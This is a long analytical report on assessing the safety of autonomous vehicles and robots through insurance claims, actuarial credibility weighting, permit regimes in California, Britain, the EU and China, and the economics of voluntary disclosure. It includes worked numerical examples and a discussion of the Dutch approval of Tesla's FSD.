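A liability claim begins when someone seeks money for damage or injury that they blame on the insured vehicle. The developer doesn't write the claim, and the insurer has a financial reason to check it. Human drivers generate the same kind of record, so comparing them with self-driving vehicles takes less adjustment than it would with federal crash reports.

The best-known example is a study by Swiss Re and Waymo, which extended their earlier work from 3.8 million driverless miles to 25.3 million in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's liability claims with a human benchmark built from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles (Waymo, 2024). Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the benchmark. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance,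 the reductions were 86% and 90%.

These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, two injury claims are compatible with a reduction of 71% to 99%, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. Both injury claims were still open when the study came out.

Swiss Re had its own data on human drivers but needed Waymo's claims and mileage for Waymo's side of the comparison. An insurer couldn't repeat the study for a company that withheld its mileage. Swiss Re does not appear to have published an update, although Waymo has now driven more than ten times the distance the study covered.

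Crash reports are a poor substitute for claims data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts Waymo's federally reported crashes at about 5.4 per million miles and its liability claims in the Swiss Re study at about 0.43 per million miles. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from reported crashes that were minor or someone else's fault. An insurer that treated every reported crash as a claim would overestimate claims more than tenfold.

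For privately owned cars, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, collects claims records that carmakers can't redact from insurers that represent 85% of the private passenger market. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Automatic front braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and the fullest bundle of features with 39% fewer. The fullest bundle was also associated with 21% fewer injury claims, but that difference could have been due to chance.

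The average claim usually became more expensive, partly because crashes break costly sensors and partly because the features mostly prevent cheap, low-speed crashes. Suppose a group of cars has eight claims of $3,000 and two of $20,000. If a feature prevents four of the small claims, the number of claims falls by 40% but the total cost falls by only 19%. An insurer that also cut its price by 40% would lose money.

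HLDI's method works less well for systems that steer. In 2024, IIHS reported no significant additional reduction in claims from partial automation in Nissans and BMWs. Those studies compared cars with and without the feature, whether or not the driver had switched it on. If drivers used it for 5% of their miles and it halved their claims on those miles, total claims would fall by 2.5%, which would be hard to detect. HLDI's collision data also come from private passenger policies, so they would exclude commercially insured robotaxi fleets.

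### Harm that never becomes a claim

A developer that insures itself can pay an injured person directly, and no outside insurer will have a record of it. Nobody has a liability claim to make if a robotaxi hits a curb and damages only itself, blocks a fire engine, or passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. People with minor injuries may also decide a claim isn't worth the trouble.

Serious claims take the longest to resolve. The Florida crash behind the $243 million verdict against Tesla was still in the courts seven years later. Insurers correct for delay by looking at how older claims developed. If only half of a year's injury claims usually arrive by the end of that year, they double the latest count. Jang expects claims from sensor-equipped vehicles to emerge faster, which would make the usual correction too large, but a new company has no older claims to base a better one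 on.

### Blending a short record with an assumption

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, usually combine a short claims record with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the company's data. This method is called credibility weighting.

Suppose an insurer's prior is 3 claims per million miles, close to the human rate for property damage claims implied by the Swiss Re study. It gives this prior the weight of 2 million miles of experience, as if it had already seen 6 claims over that distance. A firm then shows that it had 4 claims in 500,000 miles, a raw rate of 8 per million. The insurer adds the claims together and divides by the combined miles:

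(6 + 4) / (2 + 0.5) = 4 claims per million miles

The firm's own record covers 0.5 million miles and the prior counts as 2 million, so the record gets 20% of the weight and the prior gets 80%. Giving the record so little weight is sensible, because a firm with a true rate of 3 claims per million miles would have four or more claims in 0.5 million miles about 7% of the time.

New software makes the past record an even weaker guide, as Jang points out. If the firm replaces its software and the insurer counts the old miles at half weight, the estimate becomes (6 + 2) / (2 + 0.25), or about 3.6. The estimate falls without any evidence that the new version is better, so an insurer should ask for test results before giving less weight to a bad record.

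Jang applied credibility weighting to 648 Waymo crashes that occurred over about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Phoenix's own record, which covers 47 million miles, received a weight of 0.46, and Austin's, which covers 7 million, received 0.12. Austin's rate therefore fell from a raw 10.2 reported crashes per million miles to 6.1, close to the four-city average of 5.6.

Those weights imply that the average counted as much as 56 million miles of a city's own experience. By that standard, a startup's 500,000 miles would get a weight of less than 1%. But Jang compared cities served by one company, and developers probably differ from each other much more than those cities do. An insurer should trust an industry average less when it prices an unfamiliar developer, so the 2 million miles in the worked example may be more reasonable than 56 million.

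Jang also predicted crash rates for cities where the model had no Waymo record. The 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. These ranges show how quickly uncertainty grows without a local record, but their midpoints are not a sound basis for pricing. The midpoints are about 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami, far below the 2.9 in Phoenix, which had the lowest rate of the four cities studied. The model attributes much of Waymo's crash rate to its current software, and the predictions appear to leave out that effect.

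### How secrecy raises the price

A developer that explains its testing, software releases and operational design domain (ODD) gives the insurer reasons to think its claim rate is near 3. If the developer explains none of this, the insurer might still guess 3, but give that guess the weight of only 500,000 miles of driving. Under this wider prior, much higher and much lower rates are also plausible.

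Insurers charge for that uncertainty. One standard method adds a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how far the true rate might be from the estimate, to the estimated claim rate. The figures in the table include one standard deviation and are based on a gamma distribution, the usual choice for an uncertain claim rate. All figures are claims per million miles.

| What the insurer can verify | Open firm: estimate | Open firm: rate charged | Silent firm: estimate | Silent firm: rate charged |
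|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 claims in 500,000 miles | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| No claims in 500,000 miles | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Before either has a claims record, a developer that shares no data pays 29% more for insurance than one that does, even though the insurer's best estimate of their risk is the same. At $20,000 a claim, it pays about 11 cents a mile instead of 8. The same four claims would also raise its premium more, because the insurer has less reason to attribute them to bad luck.

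A wider prior can also lower a firm's rate. If the silent firm proved that it had driven 500,000 miles without a claim, its rate would fall by half, from 5.4 to 2.7. It would then pay less than the open firm with the same record, which suggests that an insurer using a wide prior shouldn't cut the rate so much for a short lucky run. The insurer could set a higher prior for unexplained software, or set a minimum rate until the fleet has driven further.

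### Terms in the contract

An insurer can also change what it covers. It can make access to vehicle data a condition of the policy, so that refusing to provide crash logs puts the cover at risk. It can exclude driving outside the car's ODD, such as in fog, but without the car's logs it may be unable to prove that the exclusion applies.

A deductible makes the developer pay the first part of each loss. With a $1 million deductible, a developer would pay for nearly all its ordinary crashes, which gives it a strong incentive to prevent them. But the insurer would hear about few of those crashes unless the contract required the developer to report claims below the deductible.

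The insurer can limit its losses from a shared fault by capping its total payment for all crashes with the same cause. The contract has to define "cause" carefully, because if one release contains two bugs, the insurer will argue that the release was the single cause, and the developer will argue that each bug was a separate cause.

Advance notice of software changes lets the insurer reprice or suspend cover before the risk changes. Companies may release updates often, so a workable clause might require advance notice only for changes to driving behavior or the operational design domain (ODD), and a monthly list of all other changes.

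### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, a US insurer, has put several of these terms into a product for ordinary drivers. Since January 2026 it has charged about 50% less for each mile driven with Tesla's FSD, first in Arizona, then in Oregon, and then in Colorado (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*). With the customer's permission, Lemonade uses Tesla's data connection to see which miles the software drove. It also uses the software version to predict risk, according to Claims Journal (2026). At launch, the offer required recent hardware and a minimum software version. In October, Lemonade extended it to older Teslas running a "Lite" version of FSD (Lemonade, 2026).

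Lemonade's data access lets it measure how far a customer drives with FSD, but this doesn't show that those miles are safer. For evidence of safety, Lemonade relies on Tesla's own figures: 52% fewer crashes overall, 63% fewer off highways and 14% fewer on highways. The caveats in Tesla's European dossier probably apply to these figures too.

Lemonade's flat discount doesn't match even Tesla's figures. Someone who uses FSD only on highways gets 50% off for a 14% reduction in crashes. If many such drivers sign up, Lemonade will undercharge them unless its other pricing factors make up the difference.

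Lemonade could soon use its own claims data to check whether the discount is justified. If 1,000 customers each drove 10,000 miles a year with FSD, they would make about 30 property damage claims at the human rate and 15 at half that rate. If the true average were 30, the chance of 15 or fewer claims in a year would be about 0.2%. Drivers would still choose the easier roads for FSD, which could lower the count, but a published result would be among the best outside evidence on the system.

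Tesla's own insurance arm offers at most 10% off some parts of the premium to customers who use FSD for at least half of their miles, according to Electrek. Lemonade's discount averages 25% for someone who uses FSD for exactly half of their miles, which is two and a half times Tesla's maximum, though Electrek calls it five times bigger. It is still odd that the insurer with the best data offers the smaller discount. Tesla may doubt that FSD saves as much as its safety page suggests, but it may also have no room to cut prices. Its insurance claims equaled 100.4% of premiums in 2025, before operating expenses, according to Collision Repair Mag.

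### Cover for humanoid robots

Standard liability policies don't usually cover the risks of robots, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Chinese insurers began selling policies that do in September 2025. The Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes a policy for two 60 kg humanoids that a university business incubator in Hubei planned to lend out for testing. The policy covered falls, fires, cybersecurity incidents and harm to third parties. The premium was about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot for a year, with a maximum payout of 500,000 yuan.

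A repair can cost from 30,000 to 300,000 yuan. Even if the insurer had no other costs, a premium of 5,000 yuan a year would cover only one of the cheapest repairs every six years. That looks low for robots that inexperienced users will test often. A robotics manager said that one of the company's robots had broken a leg while dancing and another had bumped into a person (An, 2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*).

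The insurer, PICC, designed the policy after researching what businesses needed. Wang Guojun, an insurance professor in Beijing, says the industry lacks data on how often robots have accidents, how large the losses are and what repairs cost. So a low premium isn't evidence that a humanoid is safe, because the insurer may be willing to lose money on the policy to enter a new market and collect the missing data.

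Newer policies cover the developer's own mistakes. China Pacific's September 2026 policy for robotic hands covers design defects as well as injuries to third parties (Qingdao News, 2026). In Shanghai, China Life's policy for robot makers covers development costs lost when a pilot project fails (China.com, 2026). City authorities guided the Shanghai policy's design, and its stated aim is to encourage companies to try again. That may be good industrial policy, but reducing developers' losses from failure also reduces the pressure on them to be careful.

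Buyers can apply more pressure by requiring insurance. The founder of Deyi Robotics told An that customers in Europe, Australia and elsewhere won't use the company's robots without it. In Britain, Tokio Marine HCC now insures household humanoid robots against theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

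### When insurance puts little pressure on a developer

An insurer prices only the losses it might have to pay. California has long required companies testing automated cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, about 2% of the verdict against Tesla. Suppose a startup has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 million disaster. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but if the startup's policy has a $5 million limit, the risk adds only $5,000 to its annual premium. If the startup has few other assets, it can go bankrupt and leave the victims to bear most of the remaining $195 million. Halving the risk would save the startup $2,500 a year in premiums, too little to pay for much safety work.

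A rich developer, by contrast, can pay for a disaster, so it has good reason to prevent one, but it may not need an outside insurer that would ask questions. Tesla's insurance business carried the risk on 75.9% of its premiums in 2025, up from 32.6% the year before. Independent insurers won't see the claims of customers Tesla covers itself.

Even an insurer that gets good data may be unable to share what it learns, because a developer can demand a confidentiality agreement before providing the data. An insurer that depends on a carmaker's data connection might also hesitate to sue that carmaker after a crash. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that insurers already worry about limited access to vehicle data. Some pooled results are also private. For example, HLDI's *Collision coverage* (2025) is a public summary of a longer report that only member companies can read.

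US car insurers generally have to file their rates with state regulators, and many of the filings are public, so an assessor can check what evidence an insurer gave for a discount. A business customer or a city can ask a developer for its certificate of insurance, which normally names the insurer and the coverage limits. The certificate usually omits the price and most of the exclusions, so it is worth asking for the policy itself.

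## Making evidence a condition of the permit

An insurer can charge a secretive developer more, but a developer rich enough to insure itself doesn't need the insurer. A regulator that issues permits has more leverage, because it can keep the vehicles off the road until it has seen the evidence. California, Britain, the European Union and China all require some form of evidence before they grant a permit. The regulator usually receives far more of this information than anyone else does.

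### How a reviewer tests a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road at night. At 30 mph, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 22 meters to stop, so it must detect the pedestrian at least that far away. As evidence, the developer submits 500 night trials in which the car detected a dummy at 40 meters every time.

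The reviewer has to check that the evidence fits the claim. Trials on dry roads with last year's software are weak evidence about the current version in the rain. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 37 meters to stop, so even a small loss of detection range would invalidate the argument. The reviewer should also look for cases the developer left out, such as a person pushing a bicycle. An independent auditor can also sample the raw logs, repeat some of the trials and ask engineers whether they follow the procedures in the document.

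A tidy safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had misjudged the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake.

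Reviewers can also mistake evidence of good procedures for evidence of good driving. A company may have an excellent policy for investigating near misses even though its cars have many of them. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may be reluctant to point this out. It helps to ask the developer in advance what result would make it take its cars off the road, because a developer that can't name one probably isn't testing its claim that they are safe.

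### California's permit stages

Before April 2026, California did not require companies to complete a set number of test miles at one stage before moving to the next. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and the accompanying testing rules now set minimums that depend on the type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless commercial service |
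|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles with a driver | A further 10,000 driverless miles |
| Other vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 50,000 miles with a driver | A further 50,000 driverless miles |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 miles with a driver | A further 500,000 driverless miles |

Summaries of the rules sometimes omit the driverless miles required for light vehicles. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, correctly puts the total for a light driverless car at 100,000 miles. A truck developer can drive up to 400,000 of the required miles at each stage in other states if it gives California the same reports about them.

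For a light vehicle, 50,000 miles is too short a distance to establish a crash rate. At the human rate in the IIHS study (4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles), a car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have about a one in eight chance of driving that far without a crash. The 500,000 miles required for trucks is much more informative. If the same human rate applied to trucks, one that crashed twice as often would have less than a 2% chance of covering that distance without a crash. The rules don't set a maximum number of crashes for either type of vehicle, so the mileage requirement ensures that the DMV gets some data, even if the data show a poor safety record.

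The company must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the testing rules, lists 14 elements the case must cover, including remote operation, misuse by passengers and what the company does after a crash. The evidence has to address both part failures and cases where every part works but the design isn't good enough, such as when glare blinds a working camera. Cybersecurity and the risks specific to machine learning come under separate headings.

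The DMV asks developers to describe their evidence rather than submit all of it, which it says could be "highly technical and voluminous". This is reasonable because it keeps the file readable, but it makes the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer who reads a summary of 500 successful trials can't tell whether the developer ran 600 in total. The DMV can request more information and hire outside experts, but the rules don't require it to do either.

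A bigger gap is that a company with a deployment permit could apparently replace all of its driving software without applying again. The company needs new approval for any of seven changes, such as entering a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. It must then update its safety case and, for a light vehicle, test for another 25,000 miles. New driving software is not one of the seven changes, and the permit has no expiry date.

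An earlier draft of the testing rules would have made companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. The California DMV dropped this requirement after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work was burdensome. The DMV could have answered the first objection by defining "material", for example as any change to how the car detects or avoids people. It can still request an updated safety case, but it first has to know that something has changed.

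### Restricting a fleet without banning it

The DMV's new power to restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions makes its threats more credible, since a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole company over one kind of fault. The DMV can impose a restriction at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the January draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV could finish investigating. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's cars using state freeways is a restriction of this kind.

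The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information. This would cover a repeat of the Cruise case, but only if someone discovered the misrepresentation.

The DMV may demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public, or one posted on a public platform. It can ask for video, the software version and every similar incident, and it can suspend the permit of a company that doesn't respond. A bystander's video can therefore lead the DMV to demand data that the bystander could never obtain, though the company sends the data to the DMV and not to the bystander.

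### What the public may see in California

The deployment rules don't require anyone to publish the safety case. The DMV says exemptions in the state's public records law protect confidential business information. Companies can use the courts to enforce this, as Waymo did in 2022, when a judge blocked the release of its permit file. A Waymo spokesman then told Gizmodo that technical information given to regulators "is not always appropriate for sharing with the public".

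Outsiders can still get some information. Before deployment, a company must send each local authority a notice with its operational design domain (ODD), the roads it will use and its hours of operation, and a researcher can request that notice from the city. The rules also require each plan or report in the application to include a summary of at least two pages, and a request for the summaries alone should be harder to resist than a request for the whole file. One of the 14 elements in the January draft covers only the "non-proprietary aspects" of the system's design, which a company would struggle to call a trade secret.

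The DMV can't approve a driverless deployment until 30 days after it gives public notice of the application, so outsiders have a month to send in their own crash analyses or test results.

### Three other designs

| Regime | Position in early December 2026 | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Act passed in May 2024; full permit system planned for the second half of 2027 | A yearly government report on how the vehicles perform |
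| European Union and United Nations | Type approval in force; Dutch approval of Tesla's system in April 2026 | The decision and usually little of the evidence |
| China | First Level 3 approvals in December 2025; mandatory driver-assistance standard approved | The approved models and their main limits |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take legal responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the standard of average human driving, since that includes driving while drunk or tired. The Act relies heavily on criminal law. A company commits an offense if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds required information. Senior managers can also be prosecuted, and a more serious offense applies if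 someone is killed or badly hurt as a result.

Cruise paid $500,000 for its false report to US investigators, an amount a large parent company can treat as a business expense. The British offenses carry possible prison sentences, which are harder to treat that way. But prosecutors first have to discover that information is missing, so the offenses will work best alongside inspectors who can examine the vehicles' own data.

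In Europe, national authorities approve vehicles before they go on sale, a system known as type approval. UN Regulation 157 has covered a limited form of Level 3 driving since January 2021, and Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 systems since September 2024. The EU added rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Under these rules, the authority audits how the company manages safety, checks its documents and runs physical tests, and the company reports on the vehicles after they go on sale. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, built around a safety case.

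China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a highway in Anhui province in March 2025, killing three people. The car's driver assistance was on until seconds before impact. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. Carmakers also have to file software updates with the government before releasing them, a requirement California left out.

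The first two Chinese approvals for Level 3 cars set tight limits on speed and location. One Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. An outsider can tell from these limits where to look for the cars, but the ministry does not appear to have published the test results behind them.

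### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The best recent test of the European approach came on 10 April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under the EU's exemption for new technology.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, written after questions in the Dutch parliament, describes an assessment that took more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the statistics. No outsider could have done this without Tesla's cooperation.

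RDW compared the FSD cars with recent Teslas without FSD, which avoids comparing new cars with an old national fleet. But the FSD data came from test vehicles. If trained employees supervised them, some of the difference could be due to the drivers rather than the software. RDW has not published the crash counts or the analysis needed to check this.

RDW's statement about safety since the approval is even harder to interpret. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) with FSD "without any relevant incidents". At the American rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about 60 police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if the Dutch rate were a fifth as high, they would have had about 12. Other drivers would have caused some crashes however well FSD drove, so "relevant" probably excludes many crashes, but RDW doesn't define the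 term.

In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June, it was saying "at least as safe", which is closer to the exemption's requirement that Tesla show equivalent safety. RDW also warned in April that the European and American versions are not comparable, so the approval isn't evidence about the software in American Teslas.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked for the safety file behind the approval to be kept sealed. RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. But it has made Tesla report on the system's performance monthly instead of yearly. Publishing even the mileage and crash totals from those reports would answer many of the questions above.

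The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands, although other EU countries can choose to recognize it. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, said it was assessing the system for Finnish conditions, so a second agency is reviewing Tesla's evidence. EU-wide approval needs a majority in a committee of member states. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's meeting had moved to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said a vote was possible then. RDW has also approved a new name for the system, Tesla Assisted Driving.

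ETSC, a road safety group, objects that the committee meets in private and gives outside experts no formal way to take part. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* also argues that, besides approving one product, a yes vote would require the Commission to seek matching changes to the UN rules. If so, evidence that the public can't examine could help set the standard for every carmaker.

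### The federal alternative in the United States

NHTSA has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it does not approve them or comment on them. Inside Global Tech notes that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. It would also limit the states' power to regulate those systems, so it could either increase or reduce disclosure. If NHTSA rarely examined the safety cases and California lost its permit conditions, regulators could see less safety evidence than they do now. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

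California's rules face other threats. The Teamsters union has vowed to sue, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them. According to Inside Global Tech, federal law may also override some of the design requirements, such as the indicator showing that the system is on.

### Costs, secrets and competence

A small car developer should be able to meet the mileage requirements. Five cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 100,000 miles in 200 days, and the deployment application costs $3,275. The burden is heavier for truck developers, since ten trucks that each drove 400 miles a day would need 250 days to cover a million miles. Writing a safety case probably takes about as much work for ten vehicles as for 3,000, which favors large companies. A regulator can reduce that advantage by asking for less evidence when a small fleet stays on slow roads, where it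 endangers fewer people. It shouldn't waive the safety case, because a small company's vehicle can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large company's.

Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting publication than for refusing to show the regulator anything. California contractually requires its outside experts to keep what they read confidential. According to a filing posted by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, an industry group has argued that more information should count as secret while the industry is young. Young companies may have more to lose from copying, but the public also knows least about the risks at that stage.

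It's harder to be confident that regulators can judge the evidence they receive. In an earlier round of rulemaking, motoring clubs told the California DMV that they couldn't tell what data or criteria it used to grant permits. The DMV replied that it thoroughly reviewed applications to make sure they met the requirements. The new rules have more requirements, but their central test is whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", a term they don't define.

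Volkswagen's diesel cars show the risk of relying on official approval alone. They passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. They could do this because anyone could obtain the cars and the legal limits were public. A researcher checking a robotaxi permit has no published limit to compare the vehicle with.

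Insurers gain more than researchers do from a safety case submitted only to the regulator. Once a developer has written one, it can no longer tell an insurer or a large customer that no such document exists or that preparing one would cost too much. Either can demand a copy as a condition of doing business, and a court can order the developer to produce it in a lawsuit. Researchers have no such leverage, so they learn only that the developer got its permit. They can't tell how strongly a permit indicates safety unless the regulator also publishes its reasons and the number of applicants it has turned down.

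## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Most assessors never see a permit file. They have a few crash reports, a rough mileage estimate and some videos, and the company won't comment. This procedure turns that material into a judgement that someone else can check.

1. **State the decision and the harm that matters.** "Is this company safe?" is too vague to answer. "Should this fleet grow from 120 cars to 400?" is better, and for a fleet that small the harm to count is police-reportable crashes, because deaths are too rare.
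2. **List the claims that would have to be true.** For the fleet to grow, its cars must crash no more often than human drivers and must cope with the hours and streets they will work.
3. **Place each piece of evidence against a claim.** Set aside anything that fits no claim, and record any claim with no evidence as a gap.
4. **Mark who produced the evidence, for which software version and over what exposure.**
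5. **Remove double counting** by tracing every item back to the event that started it.
6. **State a range, and say what would change it.**

Who produces a report matters even when the report is honest. Jang checked 112 crashes in which the federal form recorded an airbag deployment, and the company's narrative didn't mention the deployment in at least 20 of them.

Exposure is also hard to estimate. In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't tell whether the total included supervised driving. It probably does, since Tesla had reported only about 3.1 million driverless miles six weeks earlier. Dividing driverless crashes by the larger figure could make the cars look three times safer than they are. Electrek (2026) reported a third Tesla crash in which a remote operator was driving,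 this time in Houston, but Tesla doesn't publish how often operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

Double counting is easy to miss because repeated reports of the same incident look like independent confirmation. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 automated-vehicle incidents that had generated 565 media reports, or about 7.5 each. One crash can also lead to a petition, a federal investigation and a lawsuit, which may add new facts about the crash but are not evidence of another one.

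### Why silence might be bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that silence reveals bad results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, according to the research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010).

Suppose five robotaxi companies have one, two, three, four and five crashes per million miles. Each knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Customers know the five rates but not which company has which. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each has the average rate of 3. The best company therefore publishes its rate to show that it is safer than that. The average among the silent four is now 3.5, so the company with two crashes gains by publishing too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst company is silent. It has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can safely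 assume that a silent company has five crashes per million miles.

It depends on assumptions that often fail for driverless cars and robots:

- **Publishing has a cost.** Only companies with results good enough to repay the cost will publish, so an average company stays silent along with the bad ones. For a safety case, the cost includes the legal risk as well as the work. A company may also fear that one good report will oblige it to publish the next one.
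- **Rivals are watching.** Besides the risk to trade secrets, informed customers may shop around more and force prices down. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this can keep both good and bad firms silent even when publishing is free.
- **The company may not have the data.** Ford couldn't have published two fatal crashes that it hadn't heard about. Some companies may prefer not to look, much as a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. Companies with bad data can then hide among those with none.
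- **The audience may not react.** A company loses nothing by staying silent if passengers never ask for its crash rate.

### What happened in other markets

Research on other products suggests that sellers who disclose nothing are worse on average, but that nondisclosure is a poor guide to the quality of any one seller. Before US law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. But Dranove and Jin report that fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled brands, whereas full unraveling, in which all but the worst sellers disclose, would have left only the fattiest brands unlabeled. Only about half of health maintenance organizations, a type of US health plan, voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national reviewer. Plans that allowed publication scored better on average, but many that didn't were just as good.

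*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that removes most of the complications of real-world disclosure. In it, 324 people played 45 rounds in pairs. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. That player earned more when the other guessed a higher number, and the guesser earned more for accuracy. Players revealed 11% of the ones, 44.5% of the twos, over 80% of the threes, and about 95% of the fours and fives.

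Those rates imply that about half of the silent players had a 1 and the average hidden number was about 1.7. Guessers who got no feedback were too trusting and guessed between 2.2 and 2.3. The average guess fell to 1.9 when guessers got feedback after each round. Silence was strong evidence of a low number in this game, but the silent players knew their numbers, could reveal them for free, and could not be sued.

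### How far to move an estimate

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a company's failure to publish safety evidence should change their judgement of its safety. Suppose companies fall into three groups, with 2, 4 and 8 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 4. Before learning anything about a company, the assessor gives it a 25% chance of being in the first group, 50% the second and 25% the third.

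The assessor then estimates how likely a company in each group is to stay silent, say 50%, 70% and 90%. The probability that a silent company is in the worst group is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.225 / 0.7 = 32%

The company's silence has raised the probability that it is unsafe from one in four to about one in three. The size of the increase depends on how much more often unsafe companies stay silent than safe ones.

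| Setting | Chance of silence in the best, middle and worst groups | Probability that a silent company is in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and expected | 5%, 30%, 90% | 58% |
| Many good companies stay silent | 50%, 70%, 90% | 32% |
| Almost every company stays silent | 80%, 90%, 95% | 27% |
| Silence has nothing to do with results | Equal | 25% |

For driverless mileage, the US industry is probably near the third row, since Waymo was the only company providing its figures when IIHS published its study. For crash narratives, the first row looked more appropriate, because every robotaxi operator except Tesla published them. But even then, assuming the worst about a particular crash could be a mistake. In February 2026 Fortune described a Tesla hitting a fixed object at 17 mph as "perhaps most damning", but the narrative Tesla released in May showed that this was the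 car with the punctured tire. Other narratives that Tesla had withheld did contain worrying information, including that remote operators had crashed cars.

The weight given to a company's silence should also depend on how often it keeps information confidential. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab, to be answered under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's response is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Tesla asks for confidentiality so routinely that readers can infer almost nothing from this about the answers, which NHTSA can read.

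A developer's first safety report can reveal more than its earlier silence. According to an automatically generated news brief from the Chinese site DoNews (2026), Tesla published its first safety report on driverless robotaxis in October 2026. Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes. If that benchmark is fair, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the claim seems to conflict with the federal report of a rider who sought medical care after a Tesla hit a pothole in Dallas, so Tesla may be using a narrower definition of injury.

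Tesla may have waited to publish until it had enough miles for a meaningful result, or until the result looked good. If it publishes good results when it has them, its continued silence about FSD crashes is a little more suspicious.

### Openness is not safety

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and trust a company because it publishes a lot. In one study described by Dranove and Jin, websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, because TRUSTe did little to check them. In another study, US nursing homes got worse on the aspects of care that a public report card left out and did not significantly improve on those it included.

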